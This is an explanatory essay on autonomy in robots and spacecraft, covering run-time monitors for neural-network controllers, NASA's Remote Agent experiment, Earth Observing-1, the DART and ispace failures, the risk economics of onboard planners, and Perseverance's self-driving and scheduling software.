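By the team's figures for the wheels and the satellite's mass, a wheel that goes from rest to 1,500 rpm can turn a stationary satellite at about 12 degrees a second. The satellite turns more easily around its long axis, so the third wheel, which acts around that axis, can turn it at about 24 degrees a second at only 700 rpm. The caps on wheel speed therefore could not by themselves keep the satellite below 20 degrees a second, the rate at which the separate monitor would switch off the network. An operator would have to reset the system after a shutdown. The team also limited each unsupervised experiment to 15 minutes.

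On 30 October 2025 the network brought the satellite to within one degree of its target in 114 seconds, although its training had not included the caps. The team then trained it further, with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees a second, to keep it well within the monitor's limit. In the session of repeated turns on 17 December, the satellite's average error while holding its target was at most 0.13 degrees about any axis, though this figure relies on its own gyroscopes.

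The monitor would have ended that session if the satellite had crossed a limit, so it evidently never had to act. The test is good evidence that the network can work within the limits, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would contain a bad network.

The Astrobee flight tested a fallback. Chapin and colleagues replaced only the software that calculates forces and torques with a learned policy, and kept NASA's standard controller on board. They first tried the policy in simulators and on a granite table, where Astrobee floats on a cushion of air. On the space station, it completed seven of eight manoeuvres, including undocking, two 20-degree turns and a half-metre move. The eighth, a docking, failed, and the software switched to NASA's controller, much as a Simplex monitor would.

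A large position error triggered the switch to the standard controller. Such an error is a sign that the learned policy is doing badly, but it doesn't prove that the standard controller can recover. The learned policy was also less accurate than the standard controller, though accurate enough to meet Astrobee's requirements. The flight showed that a team can try a learned controller in space with a fallback, but not yet that the learned controller is the better choice. Chapin and colleagues expect it to have an advantage in less familiar conditions, such as moving an object of unknown mass or recovering from a broken thruster.

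### Bad data and bad monitors

A monitor can follow its rule perfectly and still fail to prevent a collision if its information is wrong. If the robot in the wall example overestimates its distance from the wall by 10 centimetres, it will start to react at 35 centimetres instead of 45 and hit the wall at about 0.63 metres a second. If the distance is right but a wet floor halves its braking, it will hit the wall at about 0.71 metres a second.

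Bad data can also set off a monitor needlessly. One of InnoCube's wheel-speed readings jumped by about 185 rpm although the satellite's motion didn't change. A jump like that near the 700 rpm limit could shut down a healthy controller. If Astrobee did misjudge its position during the failed docking, the standard controller that serves as its fallback may have had the same problem, because it relies on position estimates too.

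Defenders of run-time monitors answer that engineers can monitor the sensors as well. Auto GCAS checks its supporting systems for failures, since a faulty navigation unit might otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Extra copies of a neural network help less, because they may all make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours different algorithms or types of sensor, and applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control. Engineers can also calculate limits for the worst braking or the largest sensor error they expect, but this requires wider margins.

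The monitor itself may contain mistakes or fail along with the controller. *Certified Control* (2021) bases trust in a monitor on whether engineers have isolated it properly and whether its check is sufficient for safety. *S3A* describes a design that runs the monitor and the trusted controller on a separate processor, which helps protect them if malware infects the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues recognise that a second monitor to check the first would need a third, and so on. Engineers can avoid this by making the monitor simple enough to verify by other means, which is much harder if it has to interpret camera images.

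### When the robot has nowhere safe to go

A trusted controller also needs a safe state to aim for. A delivery robot can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft near another can move to an orbit that avoids a collision. Landers in mid-descent and vehicles under ice shelves may have no safe state available.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) offer a partial answer in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their system checks the backup controller's plan as the robot operates, so engineers don't have to prove beforehand that the backup always works. It accepts a new command only if a safe plan would still exist afterwards. If the backup fails to find a new plan, the robot follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented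 collisions. This approach helps when a safe manoeuvre is hard to find, but it can't help a lander for which none exists.

### Lost performance and harms without a boundary

Tight limits can remove the reason for using an intelligent controller. The trusted controller may perform worse, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes, so a robot that falls back on it too often loses much of the intelligent controller's benefit. The Boeing 777 has a restriction of this kind. According to *Certified Control*, its advanced controller flies the aircraft within the range of behaviour that a simpler controller, based on the older 747, would allow.

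Engineers can loosen limits as they gain experience, as the InnoCube team did. They can also let users choose the limits. F-16 pilots, for example, can select smaller buffers for low flying but get less protection. *Synergistic Simplex* describes earlier work in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one, so that the complex one triggers fewer unnecessary takeovers.

Harms that nobody can write as a boundary are harder to deal with. A household robot clearing a table might throw away a passport while moving slowly, touching nobody and staying in the right room. To enforce a rule against throwing away anything valuable, the monitor would have to recognise valuable things, which would require much the same complicated perception as the controller it supervises. *Assured Autonomy* adds that autonomous systems work in surroundings that people can't confine within clear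 boundaries and that may change abruptly.

The usual defence of run-time monitors is that they have a narrower purpose. In Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture should keep that behaviour from affecting safety. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. The passport's owner would still have to rely on the robot's training and testing, or on the robot asking before it throws anything away.

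## Why space missions kept to command sequences

In May 1999, NASA let a planner called the Remote Agent command only part of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. A single command from Earth or from the probe's own fault protection would switch the planner off. The Remote Agent met every objective NASA set for it, but most missions kept using command sequences, partly because of problems like those that came up during the test and partly because of how space agencies choose missions and judge the people who run them.

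### How the Remote Agent worked

Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe the three parts of their software. The first was an onboard planner. Its goals for the flight were to spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. From its model of the spacecraft, the planner could derive that the first goal required photographing asteroids, and that the probe had to turn to point its camera at each one. It got the choice of asteroids from the navigation software and then searched for a schedule that fitted everything in, going back to try another option whenever it reached a dead end. A plan had only 15 to 25 activities, but it took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on about a quarter of the probe's processor.

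The second part, the executive, carried out the plan. It broke an activity such as taking navigation pictures into commands and maintained the conditions the activity needed. If the camera went off while it was needed, the executive would switch it on again.

The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It tracked the executive's commands and compared the sensor readings with a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. If the spacecraft pointed slightly the wrong way, for example, Livingstone might determine that one of two thruster valves had stuck shut, but not which one. It would then recommend a way of steering that would work whichever valve was stuck. If no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft in a safe state and requested a new plan from the planner.

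### From full control to an experiment

NASA intended the Remote Agent to control Deep Space 1 for the whole mission. Its developers built a prototype in 1995 and then joined the team writing the probe's flight software. In March 1997 the project overhauled that software, basing it on Mars Pathfinder's, and reduced the Remote Agent to a separate experiment lasting at most six days during the cruise. Development cost $8 million, including $5 million spent before the change.

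In *Infusion of autonomy technology into space missions*, Aljabri, Bernard and colleagues (1998) drew lessons from the 16 months before this decision. People usually do much of a mission's planning on the ground and can keep improving their methods after launch, but a planner on the spacecraft needs its models much earlier. Autonomy also changed who did what in operating the spacecraft, and therefore in developing it. The team advised future projects to make sure they could drop late features without delaying the launch. This suggests the schedule was one reason for the cut, though probably not the only one.

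The separation made testing harder. The project told the Remote Agent team to limit its contact with the flight team, so until November 1998, a month after the launch, the software had run only with the team's own simulators. Some of the team's assumptions were wrong. For example, it had tested the planner on turns of up to 20 minutes, but some of the spacecraft's real turns took over an hour.

In March 1999 the project barred the Remote Agent from turning off the camera, because of worries about the camera's temperature, and limited it to about 12 hours of engine use so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid in July. The team compressed its six-day scenario into two days, which removed the spare time between activities and made the planner backtrack more to find a plan.

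A fault could force the planner to start again at any of the 172,800 seconds in those two days, which were too many to test. The team identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at or around them. They concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of possible starting moments, and wrote a procedure for that case. Engineers have rarely estimated how often a planner's many branches would cause trouble.

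### The flight

The project had set aside three weeks from 10 May. On 6 May a fault put the probe in safe mode, and recovery took about the first week. The project then took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid. To save time, the team skipped a 12-hour rehearsal in which the Remote Agent would have followed a plan made on Earth.

The experiment started on Monday 17 May, and the planner's behaviour soon worried its developers. The planner was backtracking much more than it had on the ground the day before, in conditions they thought were identical. They later found that the probe had a different file of target asteroids, so the planner was correctly solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admitted that their discomfort resembled critics' objections to autonomy. They concluded that people should build confidence from the tested parts of a planner's behaviour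 instead of expecting to predict all of it.

The Remote Agent then dealt with a simulated fault in the camera's switch, took its pictures and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that the Remote Agent had not turned the engine off as planned. Two of the executive's threads had deadlocked because of a timing mistake of the kind that model checking had found elsewhere in the executive two years earlier. The threads had gone through the same steps thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking.

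The probe was in no danger, and the executive still accepted simple commands, so the team used them to collect information before ending the run. By then the Remote Agent had met about 70% of its objectives. The engineers found the cause by late afternoon. In about ten hours overnight, they designed and tested a six-hour scenario to cover the other 30%.

On Wednesday the project's managers accepted the new scenario but refused to send the software patch. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, saw this as a sign of how much the managers had come to trust the software, since they were willing to give it new goals at two days' notice, which no team would normally do with a command sequence. But their refusal to send the patch shows that their trust had limits.

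In the second run, on Friday 21 May, a message about the ion engine's state got lost on its way to the Remote Agent, so the software's estimate of what the engine was doing became wrong. Sending such readings repeatedly would have prevented this, but the team had decided that the experiment didn't need it. The error did no harm, and the Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives.

Published figures for the experiment's length differ because they refer to different things. Six days was the maximum set in 1997, and two days was the planned length of the first run. Bernard and colleagues list the software as running from 5 a.m. on 17 May to 7 p.m. on 18 May, and from 7.15 a.m. to 1.30 p.m. on 21 May. (They label 18 May a Wednesday, but it was a Tuesday, which matches the rest of their account.) The first run therefore lasted 38 hours and the second just over six, for a total of about 44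 hours within a period of five days. The plan was stuck for roughly the last 12 hours of the first run. Freed and colleagues give a length of two weeks, which is too long and may refer to time reserved in the calendar.

Meeting all the objectives was an achievement, but it did not show that the Remote Agent was reliable, because the software could satisfy each objective, such as "replan following a failure", by doing it once. Two unplanned software problems in 44 hours would have worried anyone considering the Remote Agent for a ten-year mission.

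### Earth Observing-1

The next major test took place on a satellite that had already completed its main mission. NASA launched Earth Observing-1 in November 2000 to try out new instruments for a year, and kept operating it after that. By the time engineers installed the Autonomous Sciencecraft software, which began operating in January 2004, NASA risked losing only an ageing satellite.

NASA JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes the loss of the satellite as the main technical risk, since it would also have set back the whole field. As a precaution, the team ran the software on the processor of the satellite's data recorder, not on the main computer. That processor handled about 8 million instructions a second, when an ordinary PC handled 2 to 3 billion.

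A typical task was to watch Mount Etna. The satellite photographed the volcano, and the software counted the hot spots in the infrared part of the image and compared the number with an earlier one. If there was fresh lava, the satellite sent the picture to Earth and could plan another look; otherwise it could discard the picture and photograph the next target on its list. Other programs recognised floods, ice and clouds, so the satellite didn't waste radio time on pictures of cloud.

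After 20 test runs, NASA declared the software validated in May 2004. In November it became the satellite's main operations system, and it kept that role until the mission ended in 2017. By then, the satellite had taken over 67,000 pictures and the software had issued about 3 million commands, according to NASA JPL's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*. The software planned everything except changes of orbit, where a mistake would presumably have been hardest to undo.

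Annual operating costs fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006. The validation report attributes about half of the reduction, or $1 million a year, to the software. If that saving continued until 2017, it totaled more than NASA had spent on the Remote Agent. The software's lead scientist, Steve Chien, told SpaceNews that lower costs had probably persuaded NASA to extend the mission to October 2007. NASA Earth Observatory quotes a team member who said a picture cost $7,500 at first and later under $600, though part of that drop came from a network that let other satellites and ground sensors request pictures automatically.

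The pictures also became more useful. When an alert from the network sent the satellite to look at a volcano, it found heat more than 35% of the time, over 100 times the rate for an instrument that watches everywhere continuously. The comparison slightly overstates the planner's contribution, because much of the choice of where to look came from the alerts.

### Two failures without a planner

NASA's DART (Demonstration for Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, unrelated to the later DART spacecraft that struck an asteroid) showed what can happen when nobody can intervene. In April 2005 it was meant to approach an old communications satellite and manoeuvre around it using only its own software. It could not receive commands in flight. About 11 hours after launch, it bumped into the satellite.

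NASA's investigators traced the collision mainly to navigation. The speed readings from DART's satellite-positioning receiver were off by about 0.6 metres a second. When the software's own estimate drifted too far from the receiver's reading, the software reset itself and restarted from the faulty reading. This happened about every three minutes, and the repeated corrections used up propellant. DART also narrowly missed a point in space that it had to pass through before its more accurate close-range sensor could take over fully. When it collided, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres a second, but its navigation estimate placed it 130 metres away and moving slowly backwards. The collision-avoidance program relied on the same estimate, so it gave no protection.

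Unlike DART, which accepted a wrong measurement, the Japanese company ispace's lunar lander crashed in April 2023 because its software rejected a correct one. As the lander descended, it flew over the rim of a crater, and the ground below it dropped by about 3 kilometres. The altimeter measured the change correctly, but the software was programmed to ignore the altimeter if its readings differed too much from the expected altitude. From then on, the software relied on its own estimate, which reached zero when the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander continued to descend slowly until it ran out of propellant and fell.

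Both spacecraft followed rules that people had written beforehand, and neither planned or learned anything. ispace's rule was entirely predictable. Simulating the approach over the right terrain would have revealed the problem, but the company had changed the landing site late in development and had not simulated the new approach well enough. These failures are therefore poor evidence that planners are dangerous, but better evidence against relying solely on software that can't detect its own mistakes to control a spacecraft. A program like Livingstone might have done better on the Moon by checking whether the estimate was wrong rather than the altimeter, but only if its designers had included that possibility in the model.

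### A break-even calculation

A manager deciding whether to fly a planner has to weigh more science against a greater chance of losing the mission. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a mission costs $2 billion and its planned science is worth the same. A planner would add 5% to the value, or $100 million, but would also raise the chance of losing the mission by Δp. The gain equals the expected loss when

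Δp × $2 billion = $100 million

which gives Δp = 0.05. The planner is therefore worth flying if it raises the chance of loss by less than five percentage points, say from 5% to 10%. The exact limit is slightly lower because a lost mission also loses the extra science. If p is the chance of loss without the planner and g is the fractional gain in value, then

Δp = (1 − p) × g / (1 + g)

With p and g both at 5%, the planner breaks even at 4.5 points.

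In the simpler version, a planner that raises the risk of failure by two percentage points adds $40 million in expected losses and brings in $100 million. An agency that flew 20 such missions would gain $2 billion and expect to lose $800 million. But the manager of a single mission can't spread the risk over 20 missions, and most managers would probably refuse the planner.

One good reason to keep to command sequences is that nobody knows Δp. A team would need 59 missions in a row without a loss to be 95% confident that the chance of loss was below 5%, and no planner has flown on nearly that many. A cautious manager may therefore assume a value well above the true one.

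Managers also get much more blame for a loss than credit for a gain. If a mission fails because of experimental software, investigators will ask who approved the software. If the software helps the mission return 5% more data, few people will notice, because they have no mission without it to compare. A manager who gives a loss ten times the weight of an equal gain will break even at a risk of half a percentage point instead of five, and it would take 598 missions to show that the risk is that low.

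The extra science may not count at all when NASA chooses which missions to fly. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020), written by scientists and engineers mostly from NASA, points out that proposals don't treat opportunistic science, such as spotting an unexpected plume, as an intrinsic part of the mission. Its example is Dragonfly, NASA's planned rotorcraft for Saturn's moon Titan. If the gain counts for nothing, g is zero, and so is the acceptable rise in risk. Competition also pushes engineers towards designs that have flown before, since a reviewer can mark down an unfamiliar one as a risk. Each team therefore has good reason to leave autonomy to other missions, so a planner rarely builds up the flight record that would make it a safe choice.

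### Barriers inside the institutions

The pressure to avoid risk is one of three barriers that Amini and colleagues identify. Another is that NASA develops technology piece by piece, grading each piece on a scale of technology readiness. This suits a camera detector, which engineers can test in a laboratory and attach to almost any spacecraft. But autonomy affects the whole design, as well as testing, staffing and operations, so a mission can't just add it late. They cite the Remote Agent as a demonstration that never led to routine use, although Nayak and colleagues had believed in 1999 that it had made NASA's missions more willing to use such software.

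The remaining barrier is poor coordination. NASA's divisions for science, human exploration and technology have little incentive to plan autonomy together, so they pay for similar work separately and seldom reuse each other's software on later missions. *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, by Jones, Stafford and colleagues, describes a related problem across NASA, the US Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. To write software that can handle faults, developers need records of what has gone wrong on spacecraft, but these records are hard to collect and share. The paper recommends better records, more contact between developers and operators, and a safe place to test autonomous systems.

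Freed and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the software. Researchers often write it to test new ideas they can publish, and such software is unlikely to be good enough for flight. Freed and colleagues also noticed that the benefits of automation can come in jumps. Automating half of a task may cost more than leaving it alone, because people must still do the other half and exchange information with the software. The large savings come when the team no longer needs that exchange at all. This partly conflicts with their own advice to loosen control in small steps, since the early steps may look like a waste of money.

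Amini and colleagues also quote a 1980 report by a NASA study group under the astronomer Carl Sagan, which called the agency's use of computer science "conservative and unimaginative". It also predicted that autonomous mission control would cut the cost of operations to 1% of its 1975 level by 2000, which didn't happen. Many critics of NASA's culture work on autonomy themselves, and some of the caution they criticise was reasonable. The Remote Agent's managers, for example, had been asked to trust software that had first run with the real flight software only six months before.

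### The view that autonomy lowers risk

The break-even calculation assumes that a planner makes losing the mission more likely. If the planner instead reduced the chance of loss by one percentage point, it would be worth $20 million to the same $2 billion mission, even if the mission returned no additional data.

A script is safe only if conditions stay close to the prediction until people can send a new one. When conditions change faster than messages can travel, following a plan made in advance becomes riskier than letting the spacecraft decide, and Amini and colleagues argue that this is often the case. NASA accepted this for Deep Impact, which in July 2005 steered a probe into a comet about 7 kilometres across at 10 kilometres a second. Nobody on Earth could work out the comet's exact position and shape beforehand, so the probe had to navigate for itself, using a version of the navigation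 software that had flown on Deep Space 1 alongside the Remote Agent. NASA used this software again because Deep Impact couldn't work without it and because engineers could model its decisions well enough to trust them. A planner for an ordinary cruise didn't meet either condition as clearly.

Waiting for help can also delay a mission or make it miss observations. NASA's Dawn spacecraft used an ion engine, which has to run for months to build up speed. When a fault stopped the engine for four days, Dawn reached its first planned orbit around the dwarf planet Ceres 26 days late. A seven-day stop could have delayed it by about 50 days. Software that diagnosed the fault and restarted the engine could have avoided much of the delay. On a brief flyby of Europa, where radiation can easily reset a computer, a spacecraft that spent the same few days in safe mode could miss all of its observations.

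People make mistakes with command sequences, too. NASA lost the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in November 2006, five months after operators wrote data to the wrong place in its memory. The error led to a chain of faults that left a battery pointing at the Sun, which made it overheat. Bernard and colleagues add that missions already trust software to control a spacecraft's direction and respond to faults without knowing each command in advance, because engineers can predict its behaviour within limits. They thought the Remote Agent was no different in principle.

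That is true, but a planner has many more possible behaviours than a program that points an antenna. Nobody has flown two otherwise identical missions, one with a planner and one without, to compare their losses. The argument that autonomy lowers risk is strongest for landings, flybys and long periods without contact, where the alternative is clearly dangerous. For a quiet cruise, whether autonomy lowers risk is mostly a matter of judgement.

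### Many cheap robots

In their 1989 paper *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, Rodney Brooks and Anita Flynn, roboticists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the more a mission costs, the worse it would be to lose it, so engineers spend more on planning, spare parts and tests, which raises the cost again. They proposed instead to send large numbers of simple, mass-produced robots weighing 1 to 2 kilograms each. The robots would work without any control from the ground, and the mission would succeed even if many of them broke.

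If an agency divided the $2 billion among 100 robots, each would cost $20 million, and losing one would mean losing 1% of the mission. No manager would have to risk a career on a single planner. The agency would also learn how often the software failed, which it can't learn from one spacecraft.

The main weakness of sending many small robots is that copies share the same faults. Suppose ten robots each have a 50% chance of working. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 99.9%. But if all ten run the same software, and there is a 20% chance that it contains a fatal mistake, the chance of losing them all is at least 20%. On ten copies of ispace's lander, the software would have rejected the altimeter readings at the same crater rim. Sending the robots in batches and correcting the software in between would help, but it would take longer. Small robots also can't carry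 the large drills and telescopes that agencies build expensive missions to carry.

Small satellites have tested some forms of autonomy. The European Space Agency launched OPS-SAT, a satellite about the size of a shoebox, in 2019 so that outsiders could try risky software on it, and its designers planned for bugs from the start. InnoCube served a similar purpose when it flew with a neural network in late 2025. In July 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced a test on CogniSAT-6, a satellite the size of a briefcase. The satellite looked ahead along its path, found the clouds, and decided within about 90 seconds where to point its camera. SPARCS, a small space telescope launched in January 2026, carries software to adjust its exposures automatically when a star flares.

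These satellites make narrow decisions, and most of them work alone. NASA's four Starling satellites, whose results the agency described in early 2025, came a little closer to the proposal by sharing measurements and jointly choosing what to observe. Starlink has thousands of mass-produced satellites that avoid collisions autonomously, but they do one routine job close to Earth. No agency has yet sent a large group of expendable robots to explore another planet.

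Even on cheap hardware, autonomous software often can't be tested until the main work is done. SpaceNews reports that a group at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tested its AI software, OnAIR, on an experimental processor attached to the outside of the International Space Station. The group got access after the processor had finished its main tests, much as the Autonomous Sciencecraft team had on Earth Observing-1. They expected to have a year, but two months in they learned that the processor would be switched off early, and they had to fit the work into six months. Amini and colleagues want to make such access routine by using every extended mission to demonstrate autonomous software. They also want NASA to reward proposals that include autonomy and to have reviewers consider the risk of leaving new technology out.

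## How Mars rovers came to drive and schedule for themselves

Mars rovers are the main exception to NASA's preference for command sequences. By late 2025 the Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, was choosing most of its own path, and an onboard planner was scheduling most of its other work. Neither the driving software nor the planner has as much freedom as the Remote Agent, which planned its own activities from broad goals.

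Rovers are also an easier case for autonomy than most spacecraft. A rover that can't find a safe way forward can park and wait for instructions. Almost nothing on Mars moves, as IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) points out, so a rock will still be in the same place when the rover reaches it.

### How Perseverance steers

Before a drive, people send the rover a list of waypoints and mark keep-out zones that it may not enter. Between waypoints its navigation software, ENav, repeats a short cycle. (NASA often calls the whole self-driving system AutoNav.)

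1. Two cameras photograph the ground ahead from slightly different positions. Near objects shift more between the pictures than far ones, so the software can calculate the distance to each point.
2. The software turns the distances into a map of the ground's height. It looks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*.
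3. It lists the paths the rover could take over the next 6 metres or so. The rover can't steer while it is rolling, so in the set-up that *MLNav* (2022) describes, each path is one of 14 turns on the spot, then one of 11 three-metre arcs, then another of 11. That gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths.
4. It ranks the paths by factors such as travel time and roughness, and runs a safety check on the best few.
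5. The rover drives a short way along the best path that passes, and the cycle starts again with new pictures.

According to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021), the safety check, Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), estimates the lowest and highest position each wheel could have and then uses the worst combination, rather than predicting exactly how the rover will sit on the ground. Suppose the left wheel could end up anywhere from level to 10 centimetres high, and the right wheel, two metres away, anywhere from level to 10 centimetres low. ACE would use a height difference of 20 centimetres, a tilt of about 6 degrees, even though the rover will probably tilt less. The team on Earth knows the rover's path will have passed this test, even though it can't say which path the rover will take.

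ACE needs a lot of computing because it checks dozens of positions along each path. If the highest-ranked paths all fail, the rover may have to stop and work through the rest of the list. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) therefore tried using a learned model to improve the ranking. *MLNav* developed a similar idea, and in its simulations the learned ranking saved computation while the rover completed about as many drives as before. Every path still has to pass ACE, so a bad ranking wastes time but shouldn't put the rover on a path that ACE would reject.

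ACE checks only the shape of the ground, but smooth sand can still trap a rover. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) proposes supplementing this geometric check with a learned estimate of how well the rover will cope with the terrain. Perseverance already measures its slip by comparing successive pictures (visual odometry), and it stops if the slip exceeds a limit.

These stops were useful when Perseverance began climbing out of Jezero Crater. Maimone, Verma and colleagues write in *Roving on the Edge* that the team expected an easy climb up one slope of 15 to 20 degrees because it looked like ground rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser than it looked, and drive after drive ended early. The human drivers, not the software, had misjudged the slope. They eventually got the rover up by driving across the slope and backwards towards firmer ground.

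Higher up, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry failed 34 times, which was 42% of all visual odometry failures on the mission. After two drives ended early, the operators switched off the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward, and the ground there was also firm.

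### What the 90% figure counts

IEEE Spectrum reports that Curiosity drove about 6.2% of its distance autonomously, and that Perseverance had driven about 90% of its distance autonomously by 28 October 2024. The article is about a November 2025 journal paper, *Enhanced Autonomous Navigation on the Perseverance Mars Rover*, by Toupet, Ono and colleagues, some of whom developed the navigation software.

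Maimone and colleagues, writing about the period to December 2025, also put the autonomous share at over 90%. But their breakdown by driving mode gives a lower number:

| Mode | How the rover drives | Distance to 11 December 2025 | Share | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers itself around hazards | 31,857 m | 75.3% | 92.7 m per hour |
| Guarded | Follows a path from Earth, stops at obstacles | 257 m | 0.6% | 91.3 m per hour |
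| Unguarded | Follows a path from Earth | 9,911 m | 23.4% | 82.5 m per hour |

The likely explanation is that the 90% includes stretches where the software analysed the ground but didn't steer. In unguarded mode the rover can still process pictures, but it doesn't use the results. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) wrote more precisely in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that AutoNav had "evaluated" 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year.

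The 75% figure better reflects how much people let the rover decide, and it is still about 12 times Curiosity's share. The share was no higher for Perseverance's other predecessors than for Curiosity. AutoNav evaluated at most 2.4 kilometres of Opportunity's drives, about 5% of the 45 kilometres that rover covered in its lifetime.

### Faster computing and greater trust

Much of the jump from 6% to 75% came from speeding up self-driving, which used to be slow, rather than from NASA trusting its software more.

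Perseverance has the same model of main processor as Curiosity, about as powerful as a late-1990s home computer. It also inherited Curiosity's mobility mechanisms, according to *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020). But its designers added a second processor and a programmable chip that speeds up image processing. Curiosity had to stop and compute before each move, whereas Perseverance can usually compute while it drives. Masahiro Ono, who helped develop ENav, told IEEE Spectrum that this made autonomous driving roughly ten times faster.

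Drivers who chose self-driving on Curiosity covered less distance. On Perseverance, self-driven stretches have been slightly faster than unguarded ones, though the two modes were probably used on different kinds of ground. Even if planners had trusted both rovers' software equally, they would have used it far more on Perseverance.

The software also improved. JPL explains that ENav accounts for which way the rover is pointing. Because a rover is longer than it is wide, this lets Perseverance pass through gaps that Curiosity's simpler check would have ruled out, and sometimes straddle a rock. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* reports that the rover crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time that earlier rovers would have needed. The mission's goals also mattered, because Perseverance often has to drive long distances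 between sampling sites.

The effect of trust is clearer where the computer stayed the same. For the first 64 sols, people closely supervised the rover's navigation. They then let it steer itself for 95% of a month, during which it drove about 5 kilometres over 24 sols.

At first the team also forbade ENav to climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on the worst results of a Curiosity test rover on pure sand. The limit hardly mattered on the crater floor. But between 20 March and 24 May 2024 the rover couldn't steer itself at all, because the ground was too steep or too rocky for the limits in force. Engineers ran many simulations, then raised the tilt limit and revised some of the software, without changing the hardware. Perseverance then became the first rover to attempt slopes of more than 20 degrees under its own navigation.

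They were much more cautious about new code. When a software update was ready in 2025, Perseverance's full-scale double on Earth couldn't drive normally because engineers had removed some of its wheel motors for wear tests. The project installed the update that August but kept the untested driving features switched off, and some were still untested months later. Perseverance had also received only two small software patches, about one every 30 months, while Curiosity received 13 in its first ten years. Maimone and colleagues attribute the difference partly to NASA wanting Perseverance to be in working order when a later mission arrives to collect its samples.

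### Longer drives

On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in a single sol, steering itself for 403 of them. The drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes and beat the previous record of 347.7 metres, from April 2023, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). It also required careful planning by people, who started the drive as soon as the motors were warm. They used the slope of the ground to work out when the Sun would shine into the cameras, so that the rover could keep driving late into the day.

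On 11 October 2026 Perseverance's total driving distance reached 45.22 kilometres, just past Opportunity's record for any vehicle on another world. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* notes that Perseverance took five and a half years and Opportunity almost 15, but calls the comparison unfair because Opportunity ran on solar power and Perseverance runs on plutonium.

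A rover gradually loses track of its exact position as it drives for hundreds of metres, so engineers gave Perseverance a way to locate itself by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. They tested the method on 264 of the rover's past stops, according to *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars*, before the rover first used it on a drive in February 2026.

The calculation runs on a commercial processor of the type used in phones, which Perseverance originally carried to communicate with its helicopter. This chip is more than 20 times as fast as the main computers, but it has no protection against radiation. The team found at least 46 bits in its memory that can change value by themselves and wrote software to avoid them. The rover also repeats the whole calculation and accepts a position only if two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. The first time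 the system was fully used, one attempt failed because of a memory error and the next two matched.

### AEGIS and the choice of rocks

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) chooses rocks for a rover's laser. On Curiosity, the laser vaporises a tiny spot of rock from several metres away, and an instrument analyses the light this gives off to determine the rock's composition. Without AEGIS, the rover would have to wait after each drive for scientists to receive pictures of its new surroundings and pick a target.

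The AEGIS software takes a picture, finds the outlines of rocks, and scores each rock by how well properties such as size and brightness match what the scientists requested. It then aims the rover's laser at the highest-scoring rock. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis et al., 2017) reports a test over 2.5 kilometres of unexplored terrain. AEGIS picked the material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% for aiming without it.

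A success rate of 93% would be far too low for driving. If 7% of drives left the rover permanently stuck, it would last about 14 drives on average. But when AEGIS makes a poor choice, the mission loses a few minutes and measures a less interesting rock. Scientists also decide when the software may run, and it can't drive the rover. They could accept AEGIS without proof that it was always right because they knew a mistake would do little harm.

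### A planner designed to be predictable

Perseverance's onboard planner affects far more of the rover's day. JPL began work on it in 2016, started its test campaign in October 2021 and put it into regular use on 5 October 2023. Chien, one of the planner's developers, describes the process in *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025).

The planner is meant to recover the time lost to the margins built into command sequences. Curiosity often sat idle because its heaters had finished early, according to its records. Idling also wastes energy. Perseverance uses more power than it generates whenever its computer is on, so it has to put the computer to sleep for short periods during the day to recharge.

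With the planner, people still choose the activities and the period in which each may happen. The software decides when each one starts, when to switch on the heaters and when the rover sleeps. It makes a new schedule whenever the rover wakes, when an activity fails or finishes much earlier or later than expected, and about once an hour otherwise. Chien describes several cases where the developers gave up some performance to make this behaviour easier to predict and test.

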